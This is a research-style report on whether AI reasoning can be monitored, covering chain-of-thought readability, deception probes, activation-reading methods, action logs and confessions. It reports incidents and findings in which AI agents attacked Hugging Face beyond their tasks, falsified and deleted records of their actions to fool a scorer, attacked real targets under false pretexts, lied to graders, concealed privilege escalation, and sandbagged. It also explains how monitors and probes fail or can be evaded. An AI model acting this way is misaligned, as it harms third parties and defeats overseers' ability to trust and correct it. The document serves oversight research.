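Controllability has not jumped in Anthropic's Claude models as it did in Astra. In Mowshowitz's reading, larger Claude models tend to have more control over their reasoning, but the gains are modest, and under one prompt the later Mythos 5.1 had less control than Mythos Preview. Claude models used to have much more control than OpenAI's, and Astra has now caught up. A high score is therefore not unique to Astra or its design, but the sudden rise within OpenAI's models still needs explaining.

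### Reading the reasoning after an incident

Tests can be unrealistic, so real incidents are a check on whether a CoT helps. The best-documented case was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and around 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

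Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes what they found in the messages and in about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw chains of thought.

Network records and messages could show that the agents had attacked Hugging Face and how they divided the work, while their chains of thought helped investigators establish why. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and wrote reasons for joining anyway. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked, though the natural assumption would have been that they wanted to steal the answers.

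The reasoning also showed why many agents looked for ways to alter or delete the records of their own actions. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The tampering was still dangerous, but a developer who wants to prevent it from happening again needs to know that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not hide from the people in charge.

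About 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale falsified records, in which the agents made it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. This is a serious problem for monitors that read only actions, because the record of actions may be false. The CoT gave the investigators a second account to compare with that record. Greenblatt has argued that if the agents had been able to reason at length without writing their reasoning down, they could have built a much more elaborate false record and left no trace of the plan.

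*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* paraphrases the reasoning of one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to participate. Without this agent's CoT, an investigator could not easily have distinguished it from one that had simply failed to join.

The investigation also shows that such material is hard to use. Each transcript was extremely long, so the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Some of the relevant activity was missing from their data. OpenAI let them publish only thirty passages of raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than a hundred. According to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, OpenAI's own account of the incident includes almost no verbatim reasoning, so outsiders have little to check the conclusions against.

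The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and a persistent internal model. The investigators read these agents' CoTs after the attack. Their work shows that the text was good evidence for reconstructing events, but not that monitoring it would have raised an alarm in time. Investigators of a similar incident involving Astra would probably have less text to read.

#### A readable but unreliable reason

In a second incident that month, a CoT misled its readers without hiding anything. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

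AISI then recreated the exercise in simulation to study the model's reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less often.

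A monitor that accepted the written justification might classify such an attack as an honest mistake. The text mentioned the attack, so a monitor looking only for dangerous actions could still have caught it. But no monitor could have determined from the text whether the model believed its excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat the behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is a simulation.

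In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, agents wrote that they were exceeding their task. How useful a CoT is to an investigator therefore depends on how candid it is as well as how long it is, and a g-mean² score for predicting actions measures only part of this.

### The dispute over why Astra became harder to monitor

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, or looping. Many researchers attributed the model's reduced monitorability to this, but OpenAI disagrees.

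Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He said monitorability was declining for reasons unrelated to the architecture. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence. He pointed out that controllability and the ability to work without a CoT had risen together over a few generations of models.

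OpenAI also says it is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of CoTs, and quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability.

Pachocki's fuller explanation includes both intelligence and training. Better pretraining lets models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. He adds that models now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to separate the text they train from the reasoning they try to leave alone. This last factor concerns how OpenAI trains its models, so OpenAI could in principle change it.

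Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, both of Redwood Research, were alarmed by the news of recurrent depth. Greenblatt wrote that it might be the worst development for AI safety so far, though he thought that Astra's recurrence was probably limited and that the model still relied on written reasoning. Their main worry was that once a company has a design that can loop, it can increase the number of loops until most of the reasoning happens where no one can read it. This concern would apply even if recurrent depth had contributed nothing to Astra's decline.

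Mowshowitz accepts that greater capability explains a large part of the decline but thinks it doesn't explain all of it. Judging from Astra's general abilities, he would have expected a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, but AISI measured about 30. He also notes that monitorability fell most on tests where honest reasoning might count against the model.

#### What the evidence supports so far

The depth figure is reassuring about the present design, since a factor of two is far from fully latent reasoning. But Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not Sol, so outsiders don't know how much depth OpenAI added between Sol and Astra, the two models its tests compare.

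OpenAI's denial about architecture in the system card also covers only controllability. OpenAI's lifecycle study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a CoT, so recurrent depth could have helped Astra reason this way even if it had no effect on Astra's control over what it writes. Recurrent depth is unlikely to fully explain Astra's longer time horizon, because a limited increase in depth would have to produce a roughly eightfold increase in the horizon. But nobody has published how much a given increase in depth adds to a time horizon.

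The correlation Korbak cites is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any two abilities that improve over time will correlate across a few model generations. The lifecycle study's finding on perplexity is better evidence for a capability explanation of silent problem-solving, but it is less informative about controllability.

The rise in controllability is harder to explain by capability alone. Astra's control over its CoT rose during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had found in March that further training reduced such control. It is unclear what changed. Pachocki suggests that supervising messages to other agents may have contributed, and training text about CoT monitoring is another possible cause. OpenAI's checks make accidental grading of the CoT less likely, but it remains possible because the company has made that mistake before.

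The size of Mowshowitz's remainder depends heavily on contamination. If memorised problems tripled AISI's first estimate, Astra's true horizon would be about 10 minutes, only slightly above the range he expected. The higher December figure doesn't settle the size of the remainder if the new test used some of the same problems. His point about which tests fell most has partial support. On destructive actions and patients' opinions, the gap remained when responses of equal length were compared, but on the other tests it mostly disappeared when Astra wrote more. Training a model to be brief could also produce that pattern, without any tendency to conceal.

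Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline if it comes from the training environments, the data or the looping, but they have little to undo if it comes from better pretraining. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the decline in controllability.

A direct test would be to train two smaller models that differ only in recurrent depth, then measure both abilities during reinforcement learning. OpenAI could repeat the test with and without supervised messages or text about monitoring. Outside researchers cannot easily run an equivalent test on Astra because they lack its training details and OpenAI has no plans to offer the mode that makes the model answer without reasoning.

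## Substitutes that read the model's internal activations

A model computes its answer through internal activations even when it writes no reasoning. If GPT-6 Astra sandbags without mentioning it, its activations may contain evidence of that decision. Researchers look for such evidence with a probe, a small classifier that detects one chosen property, or with a second language model that describes the activations in words.

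### How a linear probe works

The simplest substitute of this kind, a linear probe, scores activations with a weighted sum. Suppose a researcher wants to detect dishonest answers from a model whose activations consist of only two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The researcher records both numbers for two honest answers and two dishonest ones.

| Answer | x₁ | x₂ | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 3 | −2 |
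| Honest | 5 | 6 | −2 |
| Dishonest | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Dishonest | 7 | 4 | 2 |

Neither number separates the groups by itself. One honest answer has a higher x₁ than one of the dishonest answers, and x₂ overlaps in the same way. But x₁ − x₂ is −1 for both honest answers and 3 for both dishonest ones. A probe can find this combination because its score has the form

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

where w₁ and w₂ are weights and b is an offset. The usual fitting method, logistic regression, turns each score into a probability of dishonesty, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts the weights and offset until the probabilities match the labels well. Here it might arrive at weights of 1 and −1 and an offset of −1, which produce the scores in the table. The honest answers then have a 12% probability of being dishonest, and the dishonest ones 88%.

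The researcher still has to choose a threshold. One way is to run the probe on 1,000 new honest answers and find the score that only 10 of them exceed, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If that score is 1.5, the probe won't flag a new answer with activations (6, 4), which scores 1. If the researcher accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold might fall to 0.8, and the probe would flag the same answer.

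A real probe has thousands of weights but works the same way. It scores every token, so the software also needs a rule for combining the scores, such as taking their average or maximum.

### What deception probes detect

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published an influential deception probe in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train this kind of probe. The researchers tell a model to pretend to be an honest person, then a deceptive one. Both times they supply the same response, such as a statement about the blue whale, and record the activations at each token. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't simply learn whether the finished statement is true. Only the instruction differs, so the probe has to learn how the instruction changes the activations.

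Apollo trained its probe on these simple statements, and the probe also worked in much more realistic settings. Its AUC was above 0.96 on tests that included sandbagging and concealed insider trading. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5.

Natarajan and colleagues found much weaker transfer when they applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open model. The probe's AUC averaged 0.689 across ten test sets. It was 0.984 when the model had explicit instructions to lie, but only 0.374 on a set in which prompts pressured the model to contradict facts it knew. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than the deceptive ones.

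Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the two training instructions explained about 71% of the variation in the probes' performance. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUC on the difficult set from 0.374 to 0.697. Using the best instructions for each set gave an average AUC of 0.797, although they chose them after seeing the test results. The best single probe averaged 0.721.

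Probes trained on examples from the test sets did far better, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the activations usually contained something that distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones. The hard part for a developer is getting labelled examples of the right kind of deception before it happens.

Researchers disagree about what these probes detect. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that they capture the intent to deceive, because changing the topic of the training statements made little difference. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Apollo's probes on responses that were false but not meant to fool anyone. Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the responses as deceptive when the model recited a line for an actor playing a student with an invented excuse, played a game in which the user had asked for wrong answers only, or made sarcastic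 remarks. Their false-alarm rates were below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie. When the model answered as a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of the responses and the other flagged 4%.

The tests by Gupta and colleagues are better evidence about intent. An instruction to pretend to be deceptive also asks for role-play and false statements, and a probe could learn to recognise either. Changing the topic of the statements doesn't rule this out. But these results cover only two probes on one model, and Gupta and colleagues warn that they may not apply to others.

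A probe with this weakness could cause problems when monitoring the calendar agent. Programmers often write tests with impossible dates to check that the program rejects them. A probe that responds to false content might flag the agent for writing such tests but miss a quiet edit to an expected value.

### Comparisons with text monitors

Companies have made the most progress with probes that detect users' attempts to misuse a model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models that read the same requests as text.

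| | Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | Google's selected probe | Plain linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

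The plain probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because it averaged the scores of all the tokens. These prompts can run to about a million tokens, so a harmful request of 50 tokens would get only 0.005% of the weight in the average. Google's selected probe averages scores within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so the text outside that window can't dilute the signal. It also uses a small neural network to weight each token.

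The selected probe was about as good as the text monitor on short attacks but worse on disguised ones. It costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run, because the model has already computed the activations. Google now uses probes in public versions of Gemini.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a newer probe that did better than a text monitor. They built it for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. The probe is a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from one token to the next, so it can take earlier messages into account when it classifies a request. They divided long agent transcripts into chunks and labelled each one, which trained the probe to distinguish a harmful request from the model's refusal.

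Alfano and colleagues set each monitor to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 users at once. In a replay of recorded attacks, the success rate would have fallen from 8.27% to 0.56% if every attack the probe flagged by the end of the response counted as blocked.

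The probe may have done better partly because an AI judge labeled both the training chunks and the test chunks, so the probe could have learned that judge's criteria for harm. Still, the result shows that a probe can be more accurate than a monitor that reads text while using less compute, at least for a well-defined kind of misuse.

It is less clear that overseers could do the same for a model's own misbehaviour. Alfano and colleagues had more than a million labelled chunks, many of which they produced by having AI systems attack other models. Genuine examples of a model planning sabotage are much rarer, and if researchers instruct a model to produce them, a probe trained on those examples may learn to recognise the instruction rather than the sabotage.

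### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only the property it was built for, but an investigator can ask an activation oracle about whatever seems relevant. The oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one from a copy of the model under study. They give it a prompt containing a question and placeholder tokens, and add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at those placeholders. The oracle then writes its answer.

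They trained it on about a million examples of three kinds of task:

- It answered questions about instructions that the other model had received, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate.
- It answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive.
- It predicted the words that came before or after the place where the researchers had recorded the activations.

This training is cheap. It took 10 hours of processor time for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for one with 70 billion.

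Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with known secrets. Twenty of these models were each trained to help users guess a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Another model followed hidden constraints that it received in code, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracles' training data included no activations from models with such secrets.

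The oracles compare less favorably with simpler methods. An investigator can begin a sentence such as "The secret is" on the user's behalf and let the model finish it. The oracles matched or beat the best method of this kind on two of the three secret-keeping tasks, but on the third, that method did better without access to activations.

An oracle's answer can also reflect the question more than the activations. An investigator who asks whether a model is hiding something may simply receive a plausible story. Natural-language autoencoders avoid this problem because nobody asks them a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. It uses two language models:

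1. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to reproduce the original activation.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of the descriptions.

Since the reconstructor sees nothing else, the description has to contain information about the activation. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

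FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the mean every time. Before the reinforcement learning, both models trained on summaries written by Claude, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reward doesn't require the description to be readable or true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

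The researchers also checked whether the descriptions corresponded to anything that affected behaviour. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description indicated that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to convert the change into activations, and added these to the model. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

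Oracles and autoencoders both produce text from activations alone, so any monitor that reads text can use their output, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

### What audits have found

Anthropic has used natural-language autoencoders to audit models before release. The most thorough published result concerns whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer was going to shut it down and was having an affair. It chose not to blackmail him. In the example Anthropic published, the model's reasoning never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

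Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then applied the method to 16 evaluations, taking descriptions from 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses showed awareness on 10 of the evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never wrote about being tested. In Anthropic's ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 (4%) showed awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

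No one can check these results against what the model really believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect its suspicion that it was being tested. Rewriting test prompts to look more like ordinary requests often reduced the measured awareness and never increased it. Adjusting the activations towards or away from that suspicion moved the measure in the expected direction. The measure is therefore useful for comparing one test with another, but a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time.

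To an overseer who reads only the CoT, a count of written remarks about being tested would have suggested that the model was unaware of being tested on those seven evaluations. The overseer might then have overestimated how representative the model's good behaviour there was.

Anthropic also found unwritten reasoning about grading. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (short commands that stand for longer code), but it used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, though the model had written nothing like this. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a similar finding from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, which appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.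 The paper also describes an early version of Mythos Preview that devised a way to gain extra computer privileges and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

The best-confirmed finding concerned an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

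Anthropic developed the method, applied it to its own models and chose which cases to publish. A controlled test provides stronger evidence that it can help an investigator. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI responses, and to hide this. AI investigators with an autoencoder could discover the hidden motive without seeing any of the training data. The result depended on which layer of the network they examined. The output of an autoencoder at a later layer often mentioned particular flaws that the model exploited but not its motive for exploiting them.

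### Invented details and missing causes

Descriptions of activations often contain false statements. For example, one description of activations from a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoders made false claims about the text "at a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead reports that unsupported details increased during training. The two teams used different measures, but neither found that longer training solves the problem.

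The general themes of the descriptions are more reliable than their specific details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having an AI judge reward true statements and penalise false ones. They used the judge only in a short final stage of training because longer use made the descriptions vague.

All these checks apply to claims about the text, which a person can verify. There is no such check for a claim that the model wanted to mislead a grader, and the error rate for such claims is unknown. One alarming description is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model had a bad motive.

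Activation oracles also produce made-up answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guessed wrong, and usually answered anyway because they had not been trained to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change the results of some simple oracles they built by about 10 percentage points. Training an oracle on the particular model it will investigate can backfire. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained on the activations of a model with a secret word could develop a blind spot for the concept that the model was hiding.

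Reading activations has also done little to explain what caused an answer. *Would this change your answer?* had three leading AI models predict whether a change to the prompt would alter another model's behaviour. With only the transcript, their AUC was between 0.79 and 0.82. None improved when also given tools that read the activations, including natural-language autoencoders, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse with two of the tools.

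Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit in an experiment with Qwen3-8B. They used descriptions of the model's activations to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The results stopped improving early in training, and changes that helped on other tests did not help on this one. One explanation they offer is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done under other circumstances. If so, it would also be hard for these methods to reveal influences such as the patient's sex in the medical experiment by Bürger and colleagues.

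A stronger model can get some of the information these methods recover by reading the text. Qwen3-8B identified an essay writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay, which shows that its activations contained information it could not readily report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay than Qwen3-8B did from either source.

The compute required is another limit. An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of many activations at once. Averaging helped show that a model's activations represented the record it was writing as fabricated, because that signal was present throughout the passage, but it made a secret word harder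 to find, because the signal for the word was strongest at a single point.

### When training changes the activations

A probe is fitted to one version of a model, and further training can change where the model's activations hold the information the probe reads. Researchers call this representational drift. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe that read information from the prompt while the model learned to program through reinforcement learning. The score of a probe fitted before this training fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe to each later version of the model avoided about half of this loss and gave a final score of 0.792.

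Drift can be much more severe. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes did little better than guessing within 1,500 further training steps. The researchers restored them by finding a mapping between the old and new activations, so the information had moved rather than disappeared. They conclude that anyone who uses probes on a model during training must recalibrate them.

How well a probe works on later versions of a model also depends on the type of probe. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would succeed at a task. One design still had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.77 on much later versions of the model, while another's fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Predicting success may be easier than detecting misbehaviour, so a developer can't assume that a deception probe would last as well.

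Refitting a probe requires new labelled examples from the updated model. A developer may not have enough of them if the new model rarely misbehaves in tests. The same shortage limits tests of CoT monitors.

#### Training against a probe

A developer might also use a probe to improve the model, by penalising activations that the probe associates with dishonesty. This carries the same risk as penalising the CoT, and the pressure is more direct. A penalty on the CoT only makes some texts less likely, whereas with a probe the training software can calculate how each of the model's weights affects the probe's score and adjust them all to lower it.

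In the two-number example, suppose training adds 3 to x₂ in every answer and adjusts the later layers to compensate, so the model behaves exactly as before. The first dishonest answer moves from (4, 1) to (4, 4), and its score falls from 2 to −1, so the old probe now classifies it as honest. A new probe could still separate honest from dishonest answers, because the difference between the two groups hasn't changed.

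*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) refits its probes as the model changes, on the grounds that a fixed probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. Training Mistral 7B this way reduced its compliance with harmful requests more than standard methods did at a similar level of usefulness.

Refitting may not always be enough. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* also examines training that pushes a model's internal state towards a reader's reconstruction of it. This training removed whatever information the reader could not recover, and even newly fitted probes lost accuracy. The model became easier to describe partly because its internal state held less information.

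Training can also make activations easier to monitor. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for writing reasoning that predicted their outputs, probes on the activations became better at predicting unsafe behaviour, even though the reward did not involve a probe. Developers may therefore be able to keep both the CoT and the activations monitorable.

### Recurrent and latent reasoning

These methods would be most valuable for a model that reasons in its activations instead of in text, but there is little evidence of how well they work on such models. The probe that Ferreira and colleagues used on small latent-reasoning models only had to detect whether the model relied on a hint.

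Bazzani and Mossing came closer to testing unwritten reasoning with an ordinary Transformer. They had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems immediately, then examined the autoencoder's description of its activations just before the answer. The descriptions often mentioned a suitable technique, such as a known formula. However, the judge checked only whether the technique was plausible for the problem, not whether the model had used it. Performance on this test also declined when the autoencoder was trained for longer, even as its reconstructions kept improving.

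In principle, a probe can work on any network, because it needs only activations and labels. But in a recurrent-depth model, which runs the same layers repeatedly, a probe fitted to a layer's activations on the first pass might not work on the fourth. A developer might need to fit and check a separate probe for each pass.

Methods that produce text have a more serious problem. They start from a language model's existing ability to describe its activations in words, and that model learned from human writing. Long chains of latent thoughts might come to involve concepts that are hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that ordinary models may already have such concepts. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

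*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report for AISI based on interviews with 25 experts, describes methods that examine a model's internals as a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would become the dominant design. A company that plans to adopt latent reasoning could first test its probes and autoencoders while it still has a readable CoT to fall back on. It could run these tests on latent-reasoning models with known secrets, as Karvonen and colleagues did with ordinary models.

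## Substitutes that use actions and the model's own reports

Probes and autoencoders need access to a model's internals. Without that access, an overseer can still examine what the model does or ask it about its work.

### What actions reveal

In the calendar job, an action-only monitor would see the edit to the test file. It might also see that the edit came after several failed repairs and that the agent never looked up which date was right. Software can log all this without the agent's cooperation, so action monitoring works on any design, including one that reasons entirely in latent thoughts. The log has to be kept where the agent can't alter it, since some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified the records of their own commands.

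An agent can't harm anyone without acting, so a complete log of its actions includes any that caused harm. But a monitor may not recognise those actions as harmful, and the log doesn't record some things that overseers want to know.

| What the overseer wants to know | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| Did the agent delete data? | The command that deleted it |
| Did it plant a security flaw? | The flawed code, which may look like an honest mistake |
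| Did it do badly on a test on purpose? | Wrong answers that look like any others |
| Did it suspect a test? | Usually nothing |

In the MonitorBench results for Ouro, an action-only monitor did fairly well when a condition was visible in the model's output, but it detected almost nothing when a user's guess influenced the answer.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors on agents that had a secret side task. Adding the CoT helped when an agent revealed the side task in its reasoning but left no evidence of it in its tool calls. The paper still uses action-only monitors for its main results, because a CoT may be missing or unfaithful. This makes the monitors more robust, but they miss some cases that the CoT would reveal. This limitation remains despite GPT-6 Astra's higher action-only scores, since monitors that could read its CoT still did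 much better.

The log also includes the agent's visible messages, which can reveal cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents had cheated by using them. In 404 runs (59.3%), the agent's text identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. But in 291 of those, the agent presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. A monitor could therefore use such text as evidence of cheating even when the agent's verdict would mislead a user.

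### Confessions

A confession is a report that a model writes after its answer, when a developer message asks for one. The model must list every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied, assess whether the answer satisfied each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgements. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this.

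In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence. These counts were wrong but could fool a careless grader. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. If the calendar agent earned a point when the test passed but lost it for admitting that it had edited the test, training would teach it to deny the edit. With separate rewards, it keeps the point for passing the test and can earn another for admitting how it did so. The drawback is that confessions make cheating visible but don't discourage it.

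On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all answers, so it doesn't measure what share of violations the model admitted. The model would have admitted about 91% of its violations if it had broken instructions in half of its answers, but only 56% if it had broken them in a tenth.

OpenAI found that almost all the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions also worked when the model had answered without any CoT, so they might replace CoT monitoring for models that write little reasoning.

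#### Why a model would admit what it hid

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model that has fooled one grader usually won't fool the next, because telling the truth is easier than constructing a convincing lie.

They give the example of a hard programming task on which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Reinforcement learning will favour the hack. If a false denial also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge that scores the confession, an honest admission will get a higher expected reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. This should be easy, since the model can show how it hacked the test and the judge has only one claim to check. The model can also offer stronger evidence when the cheating is more blatant.

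An OpenAI experiment supports this argument. It used the same weak judge to score a model's answers and confessions on tasks with word limits. The model learned to write answers that fooled the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly every failure.

Miscounted words are easy to point out, but an agent might hide a security flaw so well that the judge can't find it. The judge would then accept either an admission that pointed to the flaw or a report that everything was fine. Both would earn the same reward, so training would not favour honesty. Checking a clean report is as hard as checking the original work, and models may get better at predicting which false reports a judge will accept. The argument that honesty is easier therefore applies best to misconduct that an overseer could verify once someone pointed it out, and that a judge has some chance of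 noticing anyway.

In a later training run, Barak and colleagues found that confession training mainly helped when the model had misbehaved. The model became more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure. But results on a sandbagging test appeared to get worse. The model often admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that it had done so to avoid triggering a rule against deploying models that scored above 50%.

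They also gave confessions to monitors on OpenAI's monitorability suite. Monitors often scored lower with the confession than with the CoT, though confessions raised the score on some tests. The scores were lower partly because many of these tests check whether a hint influenced the answer, and following a hint may not break any instruction. Because the format is fixed, a model may also answer honestly about the rules it was asked to check and never mention a problem nobody anticipated.

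#### Honesty without a reward, and false confessions

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested whether ordinary training produces honest reports without a special reward. They trained a small Qwen model in 20 separate runs on puzzles that required combining four numbers to reach a target. The model already tended to report failure, and the reward depended only on solving the puzzle. The solve rate ended between 34% and 49% in every run, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

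Tiny differences could produce this spread. In the most extreme of eight tests, the researchers continued one half-finished run ten times, changing only the random sampling of the model's text, and the admission rate ended anywhere from 11% to 88%. Use of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question," varied just as much when training didn't specify when to use it, but became almost perfectly consistent when training tied it to a marker in the prompt.

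Honest reporting therefore seems to drift when nothing in training maintains it, which is a reason to reward it explicitly. A developer also can't assume that a retrained model is as honest as the last one just because it performs equally well. Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising drift from the starting model on failed answers, although this lowered the smallest models' performance on the puzzles.

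Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) questioned models trained on the outputs of 14 other models that each had a planted trait. Their confession rate varied greatly with the trait and the wording of the question. A control model with no planted trait confessed, in specific and alarming terms, to maximising engagement and collecting data, and the question largely determined the details of its confession. A confession is therefore weak evidence if it names no action that can be checked.

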